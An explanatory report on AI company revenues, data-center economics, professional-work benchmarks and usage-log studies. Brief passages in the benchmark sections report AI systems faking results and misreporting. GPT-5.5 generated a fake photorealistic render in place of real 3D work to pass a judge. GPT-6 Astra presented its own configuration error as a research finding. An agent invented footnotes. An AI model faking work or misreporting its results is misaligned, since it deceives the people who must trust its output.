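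OpenAI's growth then stopped. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. That was nearly 20% below the company's own outlook for the quarter, which implies the outlook was a little over $60 billion. People familiar with the matter put much of the blame on a weak reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

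OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments would average almost $190 billion a year if spread over four years. If its revenue grew 60% a year from $50 billion, four years of revenue would total about $740 billion, roughly enough to pay for the computing and nothing else. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. That would cover about three years of losses at the third-quarter rate if OpenAI could spend all of it, but its computing bills are due to grow. Landymore reports that OpenAI had trouble closing a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target.

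Anthropic's commitments are larger, at $895 billion, but its next year looks manageable. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, which is close to what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, and it raised $81 billion from its stock market listing in November. Paying the rest depends on future growth.

### Revenue as a measure of usefulness

You and Bye argued in August that the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is a key measure of how useful AI is. A benchmark score can rise without helping anyone, but customers were paying the two companies almost $10 billion a month. Their combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first seven or eight months of 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely double it in a year.

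To show how extreme that growth is, You and Bye extended the trend. Tripling every year would turn $100 billion into $100 trillion, about the size of today's world economy, in a little over six years. They call the calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They argue that within about six years, either the growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

Which of these happens depends partly on where the growth comes from. You and Bye distinguish progress, in which models gain new abilities, from diffusion, in which more people use the abilities models already have. Diffusion usually slows after a few years, once most of the likely users have adopted a product. If all of frontier AI is on a single adoption curve, revenue should flatten even while models improve. But if each new ability starts its own curve, revenue can keep growing as long as progress continues.

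OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and threefold in 2024. Growth sped up again around the end of 2025, when coding agents became good enough for daily work. Based on this record, the latest speedup could have been a single jump that is now fading or an early one in a long series.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure. Investors cover about half of OpenAI's operating costs, which include research as well as serving customers, so it can charge less than a company that had to cover its costs from sales. Only about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest get value that barely appears in revenue. A firm's spending on AI also doesn't show that the firm profits from it.

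The autumn figures make continued tripling look less likely. The two companies earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, 48% more than in the second, a pace that would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. But Anthropic's quarterly growth had fallen from 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's revenue then did not grow for two months. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic was on course for $100 billion of annualized revenue by the end of the year. If it gets there and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, their combined annualized revenue will have risen 43% since August, equivalent to multiplying by about 2.3 in a year. At that rate the naive extrapolation takes a little over eight years.

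Two flat months at OpenAI are weak evidence about the whole industry, particularly when a rival may be winning OpenAI's customers. They matter more to OpenAI's lenders and suppliers, because the company made its commitments on the assumption that it would keep growing.

### A break-even example

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center would have to sell about $8.5 billion of AI a year to cover its costs and give investors a normal return. The site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, including electricity. The annual total depends mostly on how long the chips last. It rises to $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. The $8.5 billion estimate implies a life of roughly five or six years.

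Two more assumptions are needed. The first is margin, here the share of revenue left after paying for computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, about 60% of its revenue, so the example uses a margin of 40%, which has to cover staff, sales and everything else. The second is an average price of $5 per million tokens, a round number chosen for illustration. Then:

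revenue needed = yearly cost of the site / (1 − margin)

tokens to sell = revenue needed / price per token

| Case | Yearly cost | Revenue needed | Tokens to sell per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $8.5 billion | $14.2 billion | 2.8 quadrillion |
| Chips last three years | $13 billion | $21.7 billion | 4.3 quadrillion |
| Chips last seven years | $7 billion | $11.7 billion | 2.3 quadrillion |
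| Margin of 20% | $8.5 billion | $10.6 billion | 2.1 quadrillion |
| Price falls to $2.50 | $8.5 billion | $14.2 billion | 5.7 quadrillion |
| Price falls to $2.50 and chips last three years | $13 billion | $21.7 billion | 8.7 quadrillion |

In the starting case, the site must sell about 90 million tokens every second. If half of its chips do research instead of serving customers, which was roughly OpenAI's split in 2025, the other half must produce all of those tokens. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) cites a lower construction cost of $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, which would reduce the revenue needed by about a quarter.

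Cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, and Google uses six. The investor Michael Burry and others argue that three or four would be more realistic, because new chips make old ones uneconomic to run. FactSet sides with the companies for now, since rental and resale prices are holding up even for Nvidia chips launched three to six years ago, but it notes that those prices partly reflect the current shortage. If chips became plentiful, old ones would lose value at about the same time as companies lost the power to charge high prices.

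The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the revenue the whole industry would need. The hyperscalers' $777 billion of spending in 2026 would build about 20 such sites at $38 billion each, which would need about $290 billion of revenue a year. The $1.1 trillion forecast for 2027 would build another 29, needing about $410 billion. Two years of construction would require about $700 billion of AI revenue a year, four times what the industry was earning in June 2026. *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a similar calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who put the requirement at $600 billion.

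This overstates the revenue needed, because some of the spending supports search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, or replaces worn-out equipment. But it shows how much the time needed to reach that revenue depends on the growth rate. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach $700 billion in about 15 months, before many of the new sites had opened. At 50% a year it would take almost three and a half years, and the first chips would be well into their working lives by then.

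### Falling prices and rising use

*AI Capex Arms Race* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls by a factor of 50 to 200 a year. The average price customers pay falls more slowly because many move to newer, more expensive models, but competition still pushes it down. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic, and in October it introduced a model that costs half as much as two others in its range.

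A lower price raises revenue only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose the site in the example sells 2.8 quadrillion tokens at $5 per million and then halves its price. If customers buy three times as many tokens, revenue rises from $14.2 billion to about $21 billion. If they buy only one and a half times as many, revenue falls to $10.6 billion and the site no longer breaks even.

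So far, use of AI has grown fast enough to make up for falling prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on a resource as it becomes cheaper to use. In June, Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, revenue would keep rising as long as the average price per token fell by less than 90% a year.

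A site can sell only as many tokens as its chips can produce. Based on Epoch AI's figures for agent capacity, each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. A developer could therefore cut its price by up to 43% and still earn as much from each chip, if customers bought all the extra output. A deeper cut would lower revenue per chip no matter how strong demand was.

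Subscriptions further weaken the link between use and revenue. When a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee hands more work to agents, the developer's costs rise but its revenue does not, at least until the subscriber reaches a usage limit.

The shortage of chips has supported prices, since a company that already sells everything it can produce gains little by charging less. That support will weaken when the new memory plants open and supply catches up, and companies will still have several years of debt to repay on the data centers they financed in 2026.

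## What benchmarks leave out: tests built from real work

Whether customers keep paying for all this computing depends on how much of their work AI can do. Benchmarks are the usual evidence, but most of them contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Several organizations have therefore built tests from the kind of work people are paid to do. In 2026, the best models' published scores on four of these tests ranged from 3% to 74%, partly because the tests define success differently.

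### How a benchmark score is produced

The makers of a benchmark write a set of tasks and decide what counts as an acceptable result. They connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run code, open files or browse the web over many steps. The model attempts every task, and a grader, which may be a program, a human expert or another AI model, marks each attempt. The score is usually the share of attempts that pass. A poor scaffold can give a good model a low score, and a careless grader can inflate a weak model's score by passing work that should fail.

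Developers want to rerun a benchmark on every new model, so its tasks need clear instructions and a definite end. Real jobs often have neither. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three tests of professional work and finds that each gives the model one fixed set of instructions and grades one final set of files. The client never changes the goal halfway through, and the model has no colleague to ask and doesn't have to consider the company's strategy or policies. The test makers also remove private data, which may leave the files simpler than real ones.

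Most benchmarks also ignore how much harm a mistake does, since a harmful error and a blank answer both score zero. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an AI agent that garbled the footnotes while copying an article into the institute's newsletter software. Its cursor then came to rest over the "publish" button, where one click would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

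### Four tests of professional work

The four tests below are closer to paid work than most benchmarks, but they differ in almost every part of their design. All the scores are from before autumn 2026, so they are out of date.

| Test | Tasks | Grader | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks that experts devised, from 44 occupations | Human experts | At least as good as an expert's work | 74% (February 2026) |
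| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects | Human evaluators | At least as good as the freelancer's work, so that a client would accept it | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers devised | AI model with a checklist | Correct facts, according to the checklist | 30% (February 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 office assignments based on many files | List of criteria | Every criterion met | 3% (June 2026) |

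OpenAI built GDPval from occupations that people do mostly on computers, in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. In one task, an account manager must prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list and international standards. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts compare the model's work with a human's and pick the better one or call a tie. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%.

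GDPval gives the model all the files it needs and no irrelevant ones, so that result may not mean parity with professionals. Brand and Burnham also point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the experts judged the work as paying customers would or were swayed by its appearance. About 5% of the tasks are now out of date in ways that help the models. One task is to forecast the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

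The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. Scale AI, a data company that built the index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance work because each project has a clear brief, a price and a finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and about $600. A judge must be able to assess the result by looking or listening, so most projects involve design, video, audio or 3D models. Scale Labs reports that AI's early successes were mainly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

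The best score on the index rose from 2.5% at its release to 15.8%, or 38 projects, in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better testing conditions account for some of the rise. The first models had one hour per project and little of the right software. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticize their drafts. However, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the time limit and software. The clearest evidence of progress is that Claude Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3% with the same tools. That comparison is not quite equal, because Fable 5 is more expensive to run and had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50.

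APEX-Agents has shorter tasks, about two hours each, but sets them in messier workplaces. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, fills each simulated workplace with duplicate files, half-finished projects and other clients' documents. In one task, the model must find the details of a data breach among these files and decide whether European law treats the exposed data as personal. The score may understate what models can do in an ordinary office, because Mercor used language models to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the scaffold, with its 79 special tools, makes the models perform worse.

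AA-Briefcase, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has the strictest rule of the four. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model reached 50%. Weak models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Strong models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A busy manager is less likely to notice those errors, so work from better models may need more careful review.

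### Scores from autumn 2026

Models have improved since then. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This gain can't be added to the 74% because the tests are different.

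AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests AI models on business workflows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The top score on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* is 68% in marketing and in operations, but 46% in customer support and 43% in human resources.

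SemiAnalysis launched a test called GDPx in November, with 206 tasks in 11 fields that include chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They say AI's effects are very uneven and many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models, so their test leaves out fields such as government and real estate. GDPx is therefore more useful than GDPval for predicting where the most expensive models will earn money, but less useful for estimating how much of the economy AI can handle.

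Two of the newer tests also account for harmful mistakes. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, work with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. On the GDPx tasks on alignment (whether a model behaves as its users intend), Astra scored 37.6% and the next best model 9.3%. SemiAnalysis credits Astra's lead largely to its asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data.

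Users were less impressed with Astra than these results suggest. The newsletter writer thezvi collected reactions in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and found them mostly negative. Every, a media and software company with 30 staff, tried the model on its own writing, design and coding. Nobody there who tried it switched to it, and it stopped too soon on coding projects. People working on hard mathematics and science problems were much happier. These are anecdotes, but they fit what the tests leave out. The model can apply its ability directly to a difficult, well-defined problem, but on a loosely defined job it must first work out what the user wants.

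### How the pass rule changes the number

The same work can get very different scores under different rules. Each row of the table compares two ways of scoring one set of results.

| Results | Looser measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on GDPval | 71% at least as good as the expert's work | 50% better than the expert's work |
| GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index | 17.9% acceptable to an AI judge | 6.3% acceptable to human judges |
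| AI agents on Mercor's consulting, banking and legal tasks | 40% solved at least once in eight attempts | Under 25% solved on the first attempt |
| Leading models on Epoch AI's staff tasks, October 2026 | 65% of the listed requirements met | No task done well enough to accept |

The two rules for scoring GDPval differ on whether a tie counts as a success or a failure. Counting ties as successes is reasonable, since a customer who can't choose between two reports could use either, and a very good human report leaves little room to do better.

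The results on the Remote Labor Index differ because of the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of the finished room. To catch that, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which AI agents still do poorly. The judge ranked the models correctly, so it is useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work they can do.

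Mercor's figures, reported in Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks*, depend on the number of attempts. The 40% figure is relevant to a user who can recognize a good answer among eight attempts, but a user who takes the first answer should expect the lower, single-attempt figure.

AI looks better when its work is judged by a low standard. Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (2026) describes research in which AI's work was mostly "minimally sufficient" and sometimes contained big mistakes. Such work may be good enough for a rough internal draft, but it would fail on AA-Briefcase.

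None of these rules is right for every purpose. A firm can learn something from the share of requirements met if it wants first drafts for its staff to improve, but it needs to know how often all the requirements are met if it wants to send the work straight to clients.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 with about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours.

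METR has skilled people do the tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task several times. A statistical program fits an S-shaped curve to the results, choosing the horizon and slope that best match the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task time)))

When the task time equals the horizon, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. Its chance of success is 86% on a one-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour task and 14% on a 64-hour task. The chance is at least 80% only on tasks of about 1.6 hours or less. An 8-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do a person's job for a day.

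In METR's first study, the best model had a horizon of about one hour, and the record had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

Those estimates are out of date, but Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a rough idea of the change since. The best score on the index rose from just under 159 in the first quarter to between 166 and 169 in September and October. The institute's approximate conversion is 5 points per doubling, which would bring the horizon to about 40 to 60 hours. This extrapolation is also subject to the uncertainty in METR's February estimate.

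METR also rated its own tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work difficult, such as unclear goals and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. In a later study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real software projects, taken from METR's experiments with developers. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready for the projects to use without further work.

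A model's horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. Epoch AI notes that METR's horizons for tasks on a visual computer screen, where the model must look and click, are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures. A model with a five-hour headline horizon would therefore have a horizon of only 3 to 7.5 minutes on these tasks. These shorter horizons have been doubling roughly twice a year, about as fast as the headline ones.

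Time horizons don't work on the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon is informative within a field such as software, where longer tasks tend to be harder for AI, but it is a poor guide to which jobs AI will be able to do.

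### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

An employer can avoid some of these problems by giving AI the same work as its staff and judging the results by the same standards. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this in early 2026 with three tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

Ho first asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code quickly made a working site, but many of the site's predictions were very different from the original's, and it lacked some features.

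For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a survey of AI forecasts. The draft had no graphs, left out some survey questions and gave explanations without evidence. Ho made about forty comments over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho decided it would be easier to start again.

The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter and the institute's website, which takes Ho about two tedious hours. One agent struggled even to copy and paste. Another moved the main text but made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI an even chance of completing the website task by late 2027, the copying task by mid-2028 and the article task by around the end of 2028.

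Epoch AI ran a larger trial in October. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research project design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the work against the requirements it would set for its own staff.

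Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. They did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the institute's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

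In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reached the same conclusion about those two newer models and four others.

These trials cover one small research organization, whose staff choose the tasks and set the standard. They can also understate progress, because Epoch AI removes a task once AI can do it. It dropped a simple charting task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Every model could therefore fail the remaining tasks in a series of trials even as AI takes over a growing share of the work.

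### Why small errors add up

A model that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps, every step must be right, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that the whole job is right is:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36, or 36%

To finish the whole job correctly 95% of the time, the model would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

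Error correction changes this a great deal. Suppose something checks each step and never rejects correct work. When it catches an error, the model tries that step once more, again with a 95% chance of success. If c is the share of errors that the check catches, then:

reliability per step = 0.95 + 0.05 × c × 0.95

| Share of errors caught | Reliability per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
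|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

A check that catches four out of five errors more than doubles the success rate without improving the model itself. In practice, the Center for AI Safety found that agents on the Remote Labor Index were too optimistic about their own work, and that results improved when a separate agent inspected the files and sent them back for revision. GPT-6 Astra had no such check in its experiment. It misread the 22% of its runs that should have warned it, and based its conclusions on the error.

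Trying again also helps less when a model tends to repeat the same mistake. If Mercor's agents had solved each task 24% of the time, with every attempt independent, they would have solved 89% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. They solved 40%, so many of the tasks must have been close to impossible for them however often they tried. Extra computing can't fix that by itself. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that in another test of professional tasks, one set-up used $630 of computing and 763 million tokens but succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

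The 36% figure can also be too pessimistic, because errors often cluster in the harder jobs. If the model gets 99% of steps right in half of its jobs and 91% in the other half, the average is still 95%, but it completes 48% of jobs without an error. Clustering may also help explain why longer freelance projects were no harder for AI. If small independent errors caused most failures, and longer projects had more steps, models should have failed more often on the longer ones. Instead, they seem to fail on particular skills, such as operating a 3D design program, that a short project can require as easily as a long one.

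In most workplaces, a person checks the AI's work. Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do. The time this saves depends on how long the checking takes, and the subtle errors of the best models take the longest to find.

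## Usage logs: what people ask AI to do and how often it succeeds

Usage logs record the tasks people bring to AI models, whereas a benchmark contains tasks chosen by its makers. Only the companies that run the models have these logs, and because the conversations are private, they can publish only statistics about them. Anthropic has done so since early 2025 in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index, and OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT in September 2025.

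### Turning conversations into statistics

For the January 2026 edition of the index, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) started with random samples of one million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and one million records from its API, which developers and businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from a single week in November 2025.

Usage logs from a single week can be unrepresentative. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, 2026, the day before US tax returns were due, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These figures come from the June 2026 edition, for which Anthropic began sampling every day.

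The samples also leave out some business use, because their API traffic includes only requests sent directly to Anthropic, not those sent through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. Each API record contains one request and its answer, with nothing to link it to earlier or later requests in the same job.

Next, Claude reads every sampled conversation and answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the user wanted help with work, coursework or something personal. Software counts the multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended ones, and Claude describes each group. Anthropic introduced this tool as Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. No employee reads the conversations, which protects users' privacy but makes mistakes hard to catch.

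Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several such mistakes. Claude will answer a question even when the conversation contains no evidence either way. If researchers ask about each user's attitude to running, it may decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running. If they ask it to name a problem in each conversation and don't allow "none" as an answer, it will name one every time. In a manual check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. The check covered only topics, not judgments about how users felt or how the model behaved. About 10% of conversations cover several topics but still go into a single group.

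The wording of a question can also affect the results. In 2026, three outside research groups designed their own studies with the tool, and Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the phrasing had produced misleading categories.

Anthropic relates conversations to jobs by matching each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. The match identifies the kind of task, but not who did it or how big it was. A student's request for homework help counts towards education occupations, and "debugging" can mean fixing one small error or reworking a whole program. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other kinds of tasks.

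Finally, Anthropic removes small groups of conversations from the results. A country or task must have at least 15 conversations from 5 accounts, and a group built from open-ended answers must have at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. These minimums protect individuals but hide rare uses. A task that comes up ten times in a million conversations is left out, and 3,000 such tasks would make up 3% of all use.

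### Coding, coursework and casual questions

Coding is the most common use of Claude. Computing tasks, which are mostly coding, peaked at 40% of chats in March 2025. That November, they made up 34% of chats and 46% of API records. The table shows two other measures across editions of the index.

| Share of sampled use | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
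| Ten most common tasks, chat | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Ten most common tasks, API | – | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Automation, chat | 41% | 49% | 45% | – |
| Augmentation, chat | 56% | 47% | 52% | Slightly higher |

*Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), gives three reasons for the fall from 24% to 19%. Programmers were moving from chat to Claude Code, a coding agent whose activity appears in the API data. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chats, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. People did not seem to be using Claude for a much wider range of work, since almost all the work tasks had appeared in earlier samples and the share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49%.

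The balance between automation (handing over a whole task) and augmentation (working on it together) has also shifted back and forth, with automation briefly overtaking augmentation in chat in August 2025. Three months later, Anthropic concluded that the August figure had exaggerated a real but slower trend toward automation. It suggested that new features, such as memory between conversations, had encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. Anthropic had also switched to a newer model for the labeling, though it expects such switches to have modest effects.

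Businesses automate more than chat users do. In November 2025, three-quarters of API records were automated, compared with less than half of chats. Companies used the API to write code and to do routine office work such as sorting email and processing invoices. The automated share of API use then fell sharply in February, perhaps because Claude Code, which people direct while it works, had become a large part of the traffic.

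How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. In the June 2026 edition, the typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one took a single human instruction. Overall, the model had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code than in chat, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. The automated share of chat could therefore stay flat while people delegated more work in another product.

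### Countries

Anthropic (2025) first published figures on Claude use by country in September 2025. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. In June 2026 Australia led with 6.40, about 46 times Haiti's 0.14, while Uruguay scored 1.89 and Brazil 0.96, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*.

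Income explains much of the gap in use between countries. A country with 1% higher GDP per person tends to have 0.7% higher use per person. People in poorer countries bring more coursework to Claude, while people in richer ones bring more personal matters and work with it more collaboratively. The top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, rose from 45% to 48% between November 2025 and February 2026, so the gap was not closing.

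Usage was becoming more even across American states, but after only three more months of data, the forecast for when it would equalize changed from 2–5 years to 5–9 years. All these scores cover only one company's product, Claude, so a country whose people use AI a great deal can still score low if they prefer ChatGPT or can't afford a Claude subscription.

### Experienced users

In the March edition, Claude judged conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often when the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the purpose and the country.

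People may be learning to use AI better with practice, but early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results are more likely to have quit before six months. To separate learning from these other explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first week, including those who quit.

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than time on the platform. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. Claude rated how well each user understood the task, so an accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a script must enforce could count as an expert. Under the strictest measure, a session was a verified success only if Claude judged it successful and found hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests. Novices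 had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge.

In sessions that produced code, professional programmers reached verified success only slightly more often than people in other occupations (34% versus 29%). Claude inferred users' expertise from the same transcripts in which it judged success, so a clearly written request could have raised both ratings.

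### Why platforms disagree

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted messages from about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Practical advice, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and programming about 4%. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to over 70% of the total in a year. At work, people used ChatGPT most often for writing, and about two-thirds of all writing requests were to change text the user supplied.

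Usage looks very different on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Its *State of AI* (2025), written with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens at the start of 2025 to over half late in the year. On models whose weights anyone can download, about half of the tokens went to role-play, which is rarely mentioned in the debate about AI and jobs.

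| Platform | Main users | What the researchers counted | Share for programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer plans, to mid-2025 | The general public | Messages | About 4% |
| Claude chat, November 2025 | Individuals, many of them technical | Conversations | 34% |
| Claude API, November 2025 | Businesses and developers | Single requests and answers | 46% |
| OpenRouter, late 2025 | Developers | Tokens | Over 50% |

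The categories don't match exactly, since the Claude figures include all computing and mathematical tasks. But most of the variation comes from who uses each platform and what the researchers counted. Suppose 99 people each ask a question that takes 500 tokens, and one programmer runs an agent that uses 500,000. Programming is then 1% of the conversations and 91% of the tokens. Counting people or conversations is better for studying how AI fits into ordinary life, while counting tokens is better for estimating the demand for chips.

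The mix of tasks can differ between platforms even within one profession. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) classifies 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Data analysis made up 34% of scientists' chats and 48% of their Claude Code sessions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists may choose different products for different tasks, but the studies also differ in design. Liao and colleagues counted messages in seven fields of science and engineering, while Anthropic counted sessions and included medicine, the social sciences and the humanities.

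### Success on longer tasks

The January edition of the index included a rough version of METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed without AI. Anthropic averaged both for each O*NET task and fitted a straight line relating success to task length. On the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more.

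| Source | Who chose the tasks | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | METR | 2 hours |
| METR's test, Claude Opus 4.5 | METR | About 5 hours |
| Claude API, before Opus 4.5 | Businesses and developers | 3.5 hours |
| Claude chat, before Opus 4.5 | Individual users | About 19 hours, by extrapolation |

One reason for the differences is that METR gives every model the same tasks, while users bring a model the tasks they expect it to do well. For example, a model might succeed 80% of the time on 40 of 100 four-hour tasks and 20% of the time on the other 60. It would score 44% on a test that includes all 100. If users brought it the 40 easier tasks and only 10 of the others, its success rate in the logs would be 68%.

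Now suppose a better model succeeds on 90% of the suitable tasks and 40% of the rest. The test score rises to 60%. If users respond by bringing it all 100 tasks, the success rate in the logs falls from 68% to 60%, even though the model has improved. Anthropic warns that better models may not have higher success rates in its data.

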